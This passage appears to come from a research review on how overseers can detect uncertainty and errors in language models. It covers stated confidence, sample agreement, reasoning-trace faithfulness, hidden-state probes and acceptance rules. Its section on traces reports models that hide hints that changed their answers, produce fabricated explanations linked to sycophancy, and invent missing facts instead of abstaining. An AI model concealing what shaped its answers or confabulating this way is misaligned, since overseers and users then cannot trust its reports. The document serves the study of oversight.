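Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, counted such mistakes on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further samples. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three.

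Stated confidence did better here than agreement, with an AUROC of 0.956 versus 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.937 versus 0.790 for Sonnet. These figures also limit how confident the models can have been in their repeated mistakes. DeepSeek's four repeated mistakes account for 4/9 of all pairs of a wrong and a right answer. Even if they caused every ranking error, their stated confidence was on average below that of about 90% of the right answers. The same calculation gives about 75% for Sonnet's two. An overseer could therefore have found some of these mistakes by asking for confidence, although six errors are too few to show how often this works.

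### What stated confidence measures

On harder questions, a model's stated confidence may predict whether it will commit to its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence, without being told that another decision would follow. In the second, it was given its answer again, along with any reasoning trace, and chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. A fictitious user would see the answer if the model committed and "I don't know" if it abstained.

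Kumaran calculated one AUROC for how well the first-phase confidence predicted the later decision and another for how well it predicted correctness, then subtracted the second from the first. In four models without reasoning, the difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 when the models chose among labeled confidence levels. When Kumaran used the probability of the answer token as the confidence measure, the difference was close to zero in most cases.

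A positive difference doesn't prove that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's stated confidence is an honest but imperfect estimate, and the model abstains whenever that confidence is below 60%. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness less well.

To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the models would abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether their answers were correct (median AUROC 0.49, about chance). If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither. Something other than evidence about the answer seems to influence both the confidence these models state and whether they abstain.

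The first result also held for four reasoning models on four benchmarks. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16. The follow-up test provides much weaker evidence for these models. After Kumaran removed the effects of token probability and correctness, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But token probability contained very little information in these models, so removing its effect changed little, and a right-or-wrong label cannot capture finer differences in how likely an answer seemed. The reasoning models could therefore be reporting an honest, imperfect estimate and abstaining when it is low.

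Kumaran also studied the *hidden states* of Gemma 4 31B, the internal activations it computes for each token, with reasoning turned off. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these hidden states. Using the hidden state just after the answer, one probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, before the model had read anything about abstaining. A second probe predicted with an AUROC of only 0.66 whether the answer was correct. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, which shows that they influence the decision.

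A model's stated confidence can be honest, in that it matches an internal state, and still be a poor guide to the truth, because that state is mostly a readiness to commit to an answer. More candid reporting would not fix that. Stated confidence is still useful to an overseer, since it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven reasoning-model comparisons where Kumaran had both measures.

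### Do traces report what shaped the answer?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace *faithful* when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, so a faithful trace can still be wrong.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the trace mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

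Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but 53.9% of those attributed to a professor and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

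In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. The increase may reflect Young's more explicit hints, changes to the model, or the different ways the two studies judged acknowledgment. Judging Young's data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. An overseer therefore can't apply a single faithfulness rate to a new model or a new kind of influence.

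These experiments are only indirect evidence about doubt because they test whether a trace mentions a cause of the answer. A trace can leave out the professor's opinion and still express the right amount of uncertainty.

They do suggest a way to investigate the fourth case. Young compared each model's answers with and without the hint, which shows the hint's influence even when the trace doesn't mention it. An overseer could likewise sample the question about the bridge with and without the professor. If including the professor changes the answer from 1931 to 1913, that shows influence, but it would not prove that the model represented 1913 as false, since the professor may have persuaded it. The overseer also has to guess which part of the prompt to remove.

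A model's own explanation may not reveal its doubt. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines whether models admit that text in their reasoning traces influenced their outputs. It links their fabricated explanations to internal activations associated with *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### Hesitation in a trace

Traces can also express doubt that the model's activations do not show. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at any point in the trace. They compared the probes with a second language model that read only the text so far. On fairly easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could identify the answer well before the second model could. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World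 Order" and went through all four options three times, although the probe had assigned one option a probability of over 90% from the start.

Boppana and colleagues found that on graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and activations moved toward the answer at about the same pace. The match was less close for gpt-oss-120b, the other large model they tested. The DeepSeek-R1 result fits earlier work, reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do well.

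They also counted how often DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realization on the easier questions. This happened in 4.5% of steps in most traces, but in 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence in the final answer never fell below 90%. That difference of roughly two to one is much weaker than the abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The timing of these moments also did not consistently match changes in the probe's confidence.

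Single words are even less informative. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looked at how sentences begin in the traces of three open models. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common markers of hesitation both before and after the model had settled on its answer.

Training on reasoning traces can add hesitant language without lowering internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Another model rated how decisive their wording was, from 0 to 1. On difficult science questions, Llama's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after training, while two estimates of its internal confidence rose by about 0.05. The result for Qwen was less clear, because its decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 but one of the two confidence estimates also fell,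 from 0.91 to 0.82.

An overseer reading a trace should therefore pay more attention to which answers the model considers than to how hesitant it sounds. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, the outside reader worked from a list of candidate answers and recovered useful confidence estimates from the traces.

### Doubt that disappears before the answer

A model can express doubt in its reasoning trace and then leave it out of the final answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that have no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't stated. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer even when the trace expressed uncertainty. Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on answerable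 problems but generally reduced abstention further.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, estimated how often a model expresses doubt in its reasoning trace but not in its answer. They made 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. The model can determine the outcome in one version of each pair but not in the other, for example because a wall hides the collision or the video stops too early. They checked about 100 unsupported answers per model. Qwen3-VL Think had expressed doubt in its trace in 24% of these cases, more than the other reasoning models they compared. Even for this model, reading the trace would have missed the problem in about three quarters of the cases.

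A change to the prompt helped much more, bringing out most of the doubt the model had not been expressing. When instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Qwen3-VL Think abstained on 74% of the unanswerable videos, up from 29%. It also wrongly abstained on 5.5% of the answerable ones, up from 1.4%.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told five open models to reply "I don't know" if a mathematics problem lacked information, but most still didn't on many of the unanswerable problems. Some models invented the missing details, and others kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted these unfinished traces at each "wait" and asked for an answer, the models correctly answered "I don't know" at least once on more than half of the problems.

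Repeated interruptions give a model many chances to say "I don't know", so Liu and colleagues also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Many of the explanations were correct. However, asking for an explanation reveals that the problem is flawed, so the model may have found the flaw only because it was told to look.

Young also found that keywords about the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, so the final answers may have been too short to include an explanation. Whatever the cause, an overseer who sees only the final answer misses most of this information.

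### Detecting doubt from hidden states

Probes can detect doubt that appears in neither the trace nor the answer. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on both answerable and unanswerable problems, so their results are better evidence than the interruptions. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most classified over 80% of problems correctly by the end of the trace.

They then used the probes to detect likely unanswerable problems during reasoning and steer the model toward abstaining. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by one percentage point.

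Pramono and colleagues found a similar internal signal in Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes trained on one type of scene could distinguish answerable from unanswerable videos of another type, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose which layer to read using the same videos they tested on.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for individual false or unsupported steps. Claude 4.5 labeled the steps in thousands of traces, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce the labels. The probes' AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93 for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes need no extra samples, so they can flag bad steps while the model is still reasoning. But in the first third of Llama's traces, when a warning would be most useful, they caught only about a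 third of the bad steps, compared with over 80% in the last third.

These probes detect errors rather than doubt. A probe trained on labeled mistakes might flag the wrong date for the bridge even if the model gives that date every time. But the probe could flag it because the reasoning resembles earlier mistakes, even if the model doesn't represent the date as doubtful. None of the probes described here was trained to recognize an answer that the model represents as false.

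Most overseers also can't read hidden states, because doing so requires the model's weights or the provider's cooperation. Even with access, an overseer needs labeled examples and has to retest the probe on each new version of the model.

### Checking stated confidence against other samples

An overseer who can see only text can still use samples to check the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model is asked when a bridge opened, and one sample answers 1934 with 100% confidence while another answers 1926 with 95%. The bridge opened in only one year, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 100%, and at least one of them must be too high.

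A single pair of conflicting answers, each given at 95% confidence, is weak evidence about the model in general, because even well-calibrated answers at that level are wrong one time in twenty. Frequent conflicts are much stronger evidence, because if the model's answers at 95% were right 95% of the time, two of them could conflict on at most about one question in ten.

With more samples, the overseer can calculate the model's minimum overconfidence without an answer key. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers, at most six can be right, so if all ten state 95% confidence, their average confidence is at least 35 percentage points too high for that question. Across many questions, the model's average overconfidence is at least its average stated confidence minus the average share of samples that give the most common answer. The model that stated a certainty of 1.0 about Walter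 Matthau's first film, while its samples disagreed, would do badly on this check.

Small inconsistencies in a model's stated confidence are normal. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about confidence in different ways, including asking for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from 100%. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For between 4% and 9% of answers, the wording alone moved stated confidence across an 80% threshold.

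Researchers use a similar comparison to measure whether a model expresses its uncertainty honestly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a measure from Yona and colleagues (2024). Let D be how decisive an answer sounds, from 0 to 1, and let C be the model's confidence, based on how rarely its other samples conflict with the answer. The score for one answer is

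F = 1 − |D − C|.

The overall score averages F evenly across all levels of C. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the paper treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

That baseline is too low for some models. A model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5, but one that always sounds 50% sure scores 0.75, because it is on average only 0.25 away from C. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that a model's wording changes with its confidence.

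Correlations avoid this problem, but they depend on how researchers measure confidence. Gani and colleagues compared the wording of individual reasoning steps with three estimates of internal confidence. The correlation was 0.45 for an estimate based on token probabilities, 0.21 for one that also uses hidden states, and 0.16 for one based on sampling. For the sampling estimate, they restarted the model before selected steps and counted how many of ten continuations were consistent with the original step. For whole traces, the correlation was 0.63 for token probabilities and 0.10 for sampling. They suggest that models may not have a single underlying level of uncertainty that words could express.

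The main objection to using agreement as a test of honesty is that agreement is a proxy for what the model believes, and it can change when the belief presumably does not, for example when the temperature rises. If a model states 90% confidence but its sampled answers show 50% agreement, it might be misreporting its doubt, or the sampling might be adding variation that has little to do with doubt.

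The minimum level of overconfidence doesn't depend on what the model believes. If ten samples give conflicting answers, most of them with high confidence, some of those confident answers are wrong, whatever caused the disagreement. The overseer learns that the stated confidence is unreliable, but not whether the model had any internal sign that it was. The check also detects no overconfidence in a model that answers 1913 ten times with 95% confidence.

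## How can an overseer turn these signals into decisions on a limited budget?

An overseer who sees only final answers can still use stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers. The overseer needs only a good ranking to choose which answers to review, but needs a confidence scale checked against past results to accept answers automatically. Stopping sampling once independent answers agree saves compute. Cutting off a single reasoning trace because its answer has stopped changing is much riskier.

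### What commercial interfaces expose

Agreement and stated confidence require only the answer text. Other signals require the reasoning text or the token probabilities, and providers of the main commercial reasoning models now withhold both.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and token-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so an overseer can never get their token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro returned no token probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and a reply confirmed that this is intended for all 3.x models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language page about using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the token-probability field as always empty.

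| Signal | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3.x | gpt-oss (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning text | Summary | Summary | Summary | Full |
| Token probabilities | No | No | No | Yes |

Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts", and OpenAI also offers a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model summarizes Claude's reasoning and that no setting returns the original. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal. The full reasoning is available for open models, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes.

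The experiments on doubt in reasoning traces mostly used open models' full traces. Their results may not apply to summaries, which may leave out a rejected candidate or a moment of hesitation. But OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, so an overseer can still check whether responses with unusually long traces are wrong more often.

### When to accept an answer

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining scores 0. If an answer is right with probability p, accepting it earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average, which is positive when p is above 80%. For a gain of G and a loss of L, accepting is better than declining when p is above L/(G + L).

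The threshold rises if there is a good alternative to the model's answer. If a human can supply the right answer for a half-point deduction, sending the question to the human scores 0.5 points. Accepting the model's answer is then better only if 5p − 4 is above 0.5, or p is above 90%.

This rule works only if the confidence scores are calibrated. In the table of ten invented answers, the answers with 90% confidence were right 75% of the time. They would pass the 80% threshold but lose an average of 0.25 points each.

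Suppose the overseer has 1,000 answers and time to review 100. Sorting them by confidence and taking the lowest 100 gives the same list even if every confidence is twice what it should be, so only discrimination matters, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ties can be a problem, though. If the signal is agreement between two samples and they disagree on 250 questions, the overseer has to pick 100 of those at random, unless stated confidence is added to break the ties.

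An overseer can use a record of past answers to turn a ranking into probabilities. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes: p = 1/(1 + exp(−(As + B))), where s is the score and A and B are the fitted numbers. The entropy of sampled answers ranks answers well but is not a probability, so Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use Platt scaling to convert it into one.

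Answers just above the score threshold have to be right at least 80% of the time. Looking at the average accuracy of all accepted answers instead makes it easy to set the threshold too low. Suppose 95 of 100 high-scoring answers are right, along with 30 of 50 medium-scoring ones. Accepting both groups gives an average accuracy of 83%, but it lowers the total from 95 − 4 × 5 = 75 points to 125 − 4 × 25 = 25, because the medium-scoring answers are right only 60% of the time.

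Checking a group's accuracy takes a fair amount of data. If 85 of 100 past answers in a group were right, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could still be below 80%. With 400 answers, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

### Sampling until the answers agree

Drawing the same number of samples for every question wastes many of them. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested four open models on seven datasets, with up to 128 samples per question. It compared the number of samples that gave the best accuracy on each question with the number that gave the best accuracy on the whole dataset. With majority voting, the average question needed only 6% to 50% of the whole-dataset number, depending on the model and dataset.

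An overseer cannot save that much in practice, because a question the model always gets wrong counts as needing one sample, and nobody can identify such questions without knowing the answers. The researchers also trained a predictor that sets the number of samples before the model starts. It cut waiting time and memory use by more than half and changed accuracy by less than 2%, but it has to read the model's hidden states.

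An overseer who sees only the answers can decide after each sample whether to draw another. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a rule for this that Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let v₁ and v₂ be the numbers of votes for the two most common answers. Before any votes, the rule treats every possible split between these two answers as equally likely. Given the votes, the leader's true share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and the overseer stops sampling once that share is likely enough to be above one half.

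With a 95% threshold, three matching answers are not enough, because the probability is 93.8%. A fourth raises it to 96.9%, and sampling stops. If one answer disagrees, the vote has to reach 6 to 1 before sampling stops, and if two disagree, 8 to 2. An easy question therefore uses four samples, where a fixed budget might use 10 or 40.

Checking after every sample makes it more likely that an answer will take a convincing lead by chance. *CITE* (2026) offers a rule that limits the probability of naming the wrong leader no matter when sampling stops. Such guarantees can require many samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that, at 95% confidence, cannot stop before 53 unanimous samples, so it saves nothing when the budget is 20. That rule relies on a conservative bound, and others can stop sooner.

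Close votes take many samples to settle under any rule. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites results showing that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers, so halving the gap takes about four times as many samples. *BARS* (2026) therefore lets the software refuse to answer, which an overseer can treat as a reason for human review.

All these rules find the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong. They also draw the fewest samples on unanimous questions, including those where the model repeats the same mistake, as GPT-4.1 often did in Ding's audit. An overseer could use some of the compute this saves for a different kind of check. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* compares an answer reasoned in words with one computed by a program the model writes, and can stop when the two match.

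When the provider runs the vote, as in the setting that *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) studies, the user receives the winning answer. The user also needs the vote counts to tell whether the model is unsure.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Another way to save samples is to give more weight to the answers the model is surer of. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call their version *CISC*, for confidence-informed self-consistency. After each reasoning trace, they ask the model to assess its answer, which adds about 20 tokens of input and one of output. The weight of trace i is

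wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T),

where cᵢ is its confidence and T controls how much confidence counts. The answer with the largest total weight wins.

Suppose three traces answer 79 with a confidence of 0.2 each, and two answer 80 with 0.9 each. A plain vote picks 79. With T = 0.5, the answer 80 gets 73% of the weight and wins. As T grows, the weights become more equal and the method approaches a plain vote.

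Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models on four sets of reasoning questions. The best confidence measure was P(True), the probability that the model judges its own answer correct. With P(True), five traces did as well as a plain vote among 8.4 on average, and ten did as well as 18.6, reductions of 41% and 46% in the number of traces. For the same number of traces, accuracy rose by only 1.1% to 1.6%. This small gain can replace many traces because a plain vote improves slowly after the first few.

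The table shows results for four measures with ten traces. The third column shows how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question.

| Confidence measure | ECE after rescaling | Right answer ranked higher | Traces saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, yes or no | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
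| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated measure saved the fewest traces. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain why with the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it gives every answer to an easy question 95% confidence and every answer to a hard one 5%, it is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUROC is also 0.95. But all answers to the same question have the same confidence, so weighting votes by confidence cannot change which answer wins.

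An overseer has to test a signal on the decision it will support. The overseer needs a signal that ranks answers across questions when choosing which questions to review, and one that ranks answers to the same question when choosing among samples.

P(True) requires token probabilities, so an overseer of a closed reasoning model would have to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and could expect savings closer to 30%. The savings may be smaller still with newer models, since Althoubi found no reliable gain from weighting votes by confidence. Where token probabilities are available, an alternative is Fu and colleagues' DeepConf, which discards low-confidence traces.

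### Stopping a reasoning trace early

Long traces use a lot of compute, so some systems stop a model once its answer seems settled. They repeatedly interrupt one trace, ask for the current answer, and stop when several answers in a row agree. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 versions of this rule on two open models and three sets of mathematics problems.

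Before looking at the results, the researchers set three standards for the rules. The strictest allowed a loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy and required a saving of at least 10% of tokens. The loosest allowed a loss of 3.5 points for a saving of 30%. No rule met any of the three. Among the rules that lost no more than one point, the best saved 0.2% of tokens when each combination of model, dataset and random seed counted equally. When the researchers pooled all the problems instead, the best such rule fell just short of the required 10%.

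In one trace, the model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46. Across 1,500 traces, stopping each one at the first point where three consecutive answers agreed without hedging gave the right answer 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished traces.

Early answers often depend on how the request for an answer is worded. In the first tenth of a trace, two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. A model prompted for an answer before it has finished reasoning still has to write something, and it may write the same placeholder repeatedly.

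Requiring more matching answers before stopping reduces premature stops but saves fewer tokens. When the rule required 12 matching answers, it saved 32% of tokens, and 10.6% of its stops were on an answer that the model later abandoned. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction and only 16 preserved a right answer that the model would have lost. When the rule required 30 matching answers, 7.2% of its stops were still on an answer that the model later abandoned, and it saved only 8% of tokens.

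Unlike independent samples, these repeated answers all come from the same line of reasoning, so an early mistake can affect every one. Confidence was a better stopping signal. DEER, a method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, met all three standards. At the setting that met the strictest standard, it saved 28.2% of tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy. A higher confidence threshold saved 20.8% with no loss of accuracy. When Mo and colleagues measured confidence at the points where they had checked agreement, the safe saving was still 13.9%, so the choice of stopping points explains only part of the difference.

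Both approaches require interrupting a trace, which the commercial interfaces above do not allow. Users of those interfaces can choose a lower effort setting instead. Mo and colleagues tested only competition mathematics, and their result concerns agreement used alone, so agreement may still help when combined with another signal.

### Training a model to predict its own agreement

If sampling reveals useful doubt, developers can try to train a model to report that doubt after one answer. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, did this without an answer key. They sampled several responses per question and recorded the model's P(True) for each. The training target for an answer y is its confidence-weighted share of the samples:

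target(y) = (sum of confidences for samples that answer y) / (sum of all confidences).

If two samples answer 80 with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and a third answers 79 with 0.4, the target is 1.6/2.0 = 80% for the first answer and 20% for the second. Training moves P(True) toward these targets and also makes the model more likely to produce its high-scoring responses.

ECE fell in all 18 combinations of three small models and six datasets. AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose in 13 and fell in five. Some of the largest improvements in ECE started from an odd baseline. On grade-school mathematics, the untrained Qwen model was right 89% of the time but had an ECE of 0.87, which implies an average confidence of about 2%. The training may largely have corrected how that model responded to the confidence question.

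Huang and colleagues then used confidence to decide when to stop sampling, accepting the first response whose confidence exceeded a threshold. With a budget of 16 samples, this gave Llama 83.6% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 81.0% for a plain vote. But the untrained model's confidence scores gave 83.4% on the same responses. Training the confidence scores added at most 0.6 points in eight of nine such comparisons and six points in the other. This fits Taubenfeld and colleagues' finding that better calibration helps little in choosing among answers to the same question.

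Jenane and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write a short reasoning trace about its uncertainty and then state a number. They measured how widely its sampled answers spread in meaning, used Platt scaling to turn the spread into a probability of error t, and rewarded the model for stating a number u close to it:

reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|).

They compared this with a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (u − o)², where u is the model's reported probability of error and o is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If an answer is wrong with probability q, the expected penalty is q(1 − u)² + (1 − q)u². This is lowest at u = q, so the model does best by reporting its true probability of error.

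| Training | ECE, factual | AUROC, factual | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Target from samples | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The model trained only on factual questions, so the mathematics results show how well its confidence carried over. Both rewards improved discrimination by about the same amount, but only the one with a sample-based target also improved calibration on mathematics. One reason could be that a right-or-wrong label gives little information about a single question, while a spread measured from several samples changes gradually. The evidence comes from one model, so it does not establish which reward is better.

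Training on agreement also passes on its main weakness, which is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, but the model answers 1913 in every sample. The numerator in Huang and colleagues' formula then equals the denominator, so the target is 100%. The target would be 100% even if the model gave each answer a confidence of only 30%, so training would teach it to stop expressing that doubt.

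Platt scaling reduces this problem but does not remove it. If 20% of unanimous answers in the labeled data are wrong, the fitted curve can assign all unanimous answers about a 20% chance of error. Their average confidence is then right, but the curve doesn't show which ones are wrong. The Brier reward uses the correctness of each answer, so it could teach a model to recognize some repeated mistakes if something in the model's internal state distinguishes them. In Jenane and colleagues' test, training with this reward gave only a slightly higher AUROC on factual questions.

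### Documents, code and agents

Counting votes works when the answers are numbers or names. But ten reports on the same subject will all differ, and ten correct programs may too, so an overseer has to compare something other than the complete text.

For a long document, one option is to compare individual claims across sampled versions. SelfCheckGPT works this way when it looks for sentences that other samples contradict. This takes many comparisons, since checking 40 claims against nine other versions requires 360. A claim that appears in only one version is hard to interpret, because it could be an invention or a true detail that the others left out. Comparing versions also can't reveal a point that all of them omit.

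When the samples are code, the overseer can run the programs and compare their results. Two sorting programs may have almost no text in common but return the same list for every input. If they return different lists for the same input, at least one is probably wrong. Agreement on a few inputs is weaker evidence, since every program might fail on the same unusual case, such as an empty list. Tests written independently of the model are a better check on mistakes that all the samples share.

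*Agents* are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or editing files. Voting still works if the task ends in a short answer. Wang, Zhang and Wang included BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, and its questions needed on average 23% to 36% of the shared number of samples. The method in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* also counts the most common class of response, so someone must first define which responses belong together.

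Voting is harder when actions have consequences, because an agent cannot send an email ten times to see whether the versions agree. The overseer can run several copies in a test environment, or sample only the next action before the agent takes it. Either way, different actions may be equally sensible, so disagreement does not always indicate doubt. Small risks also accumulate over many steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 67%.

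An agent can also express doubt by asking a question. In a guide, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification when the reply could change the result. The guide also includes a prompt developers can use to make the model ask less often before acting. An overseer who uses it gets fewer interruptions but loses some of these warnings.

The acceptance rule still applies to actions, with a different loss for each. If a useful action gains 1 point and a mistaken file search loses 0.1, the agent can proceed at any confidence above 9%. If a mistaken deletion loses 99 points, it should proceed only above 99%. At 99% accuracy, 100 past deletions would include about one mistake, too few to check the threshold, so requiring human approval is safer.
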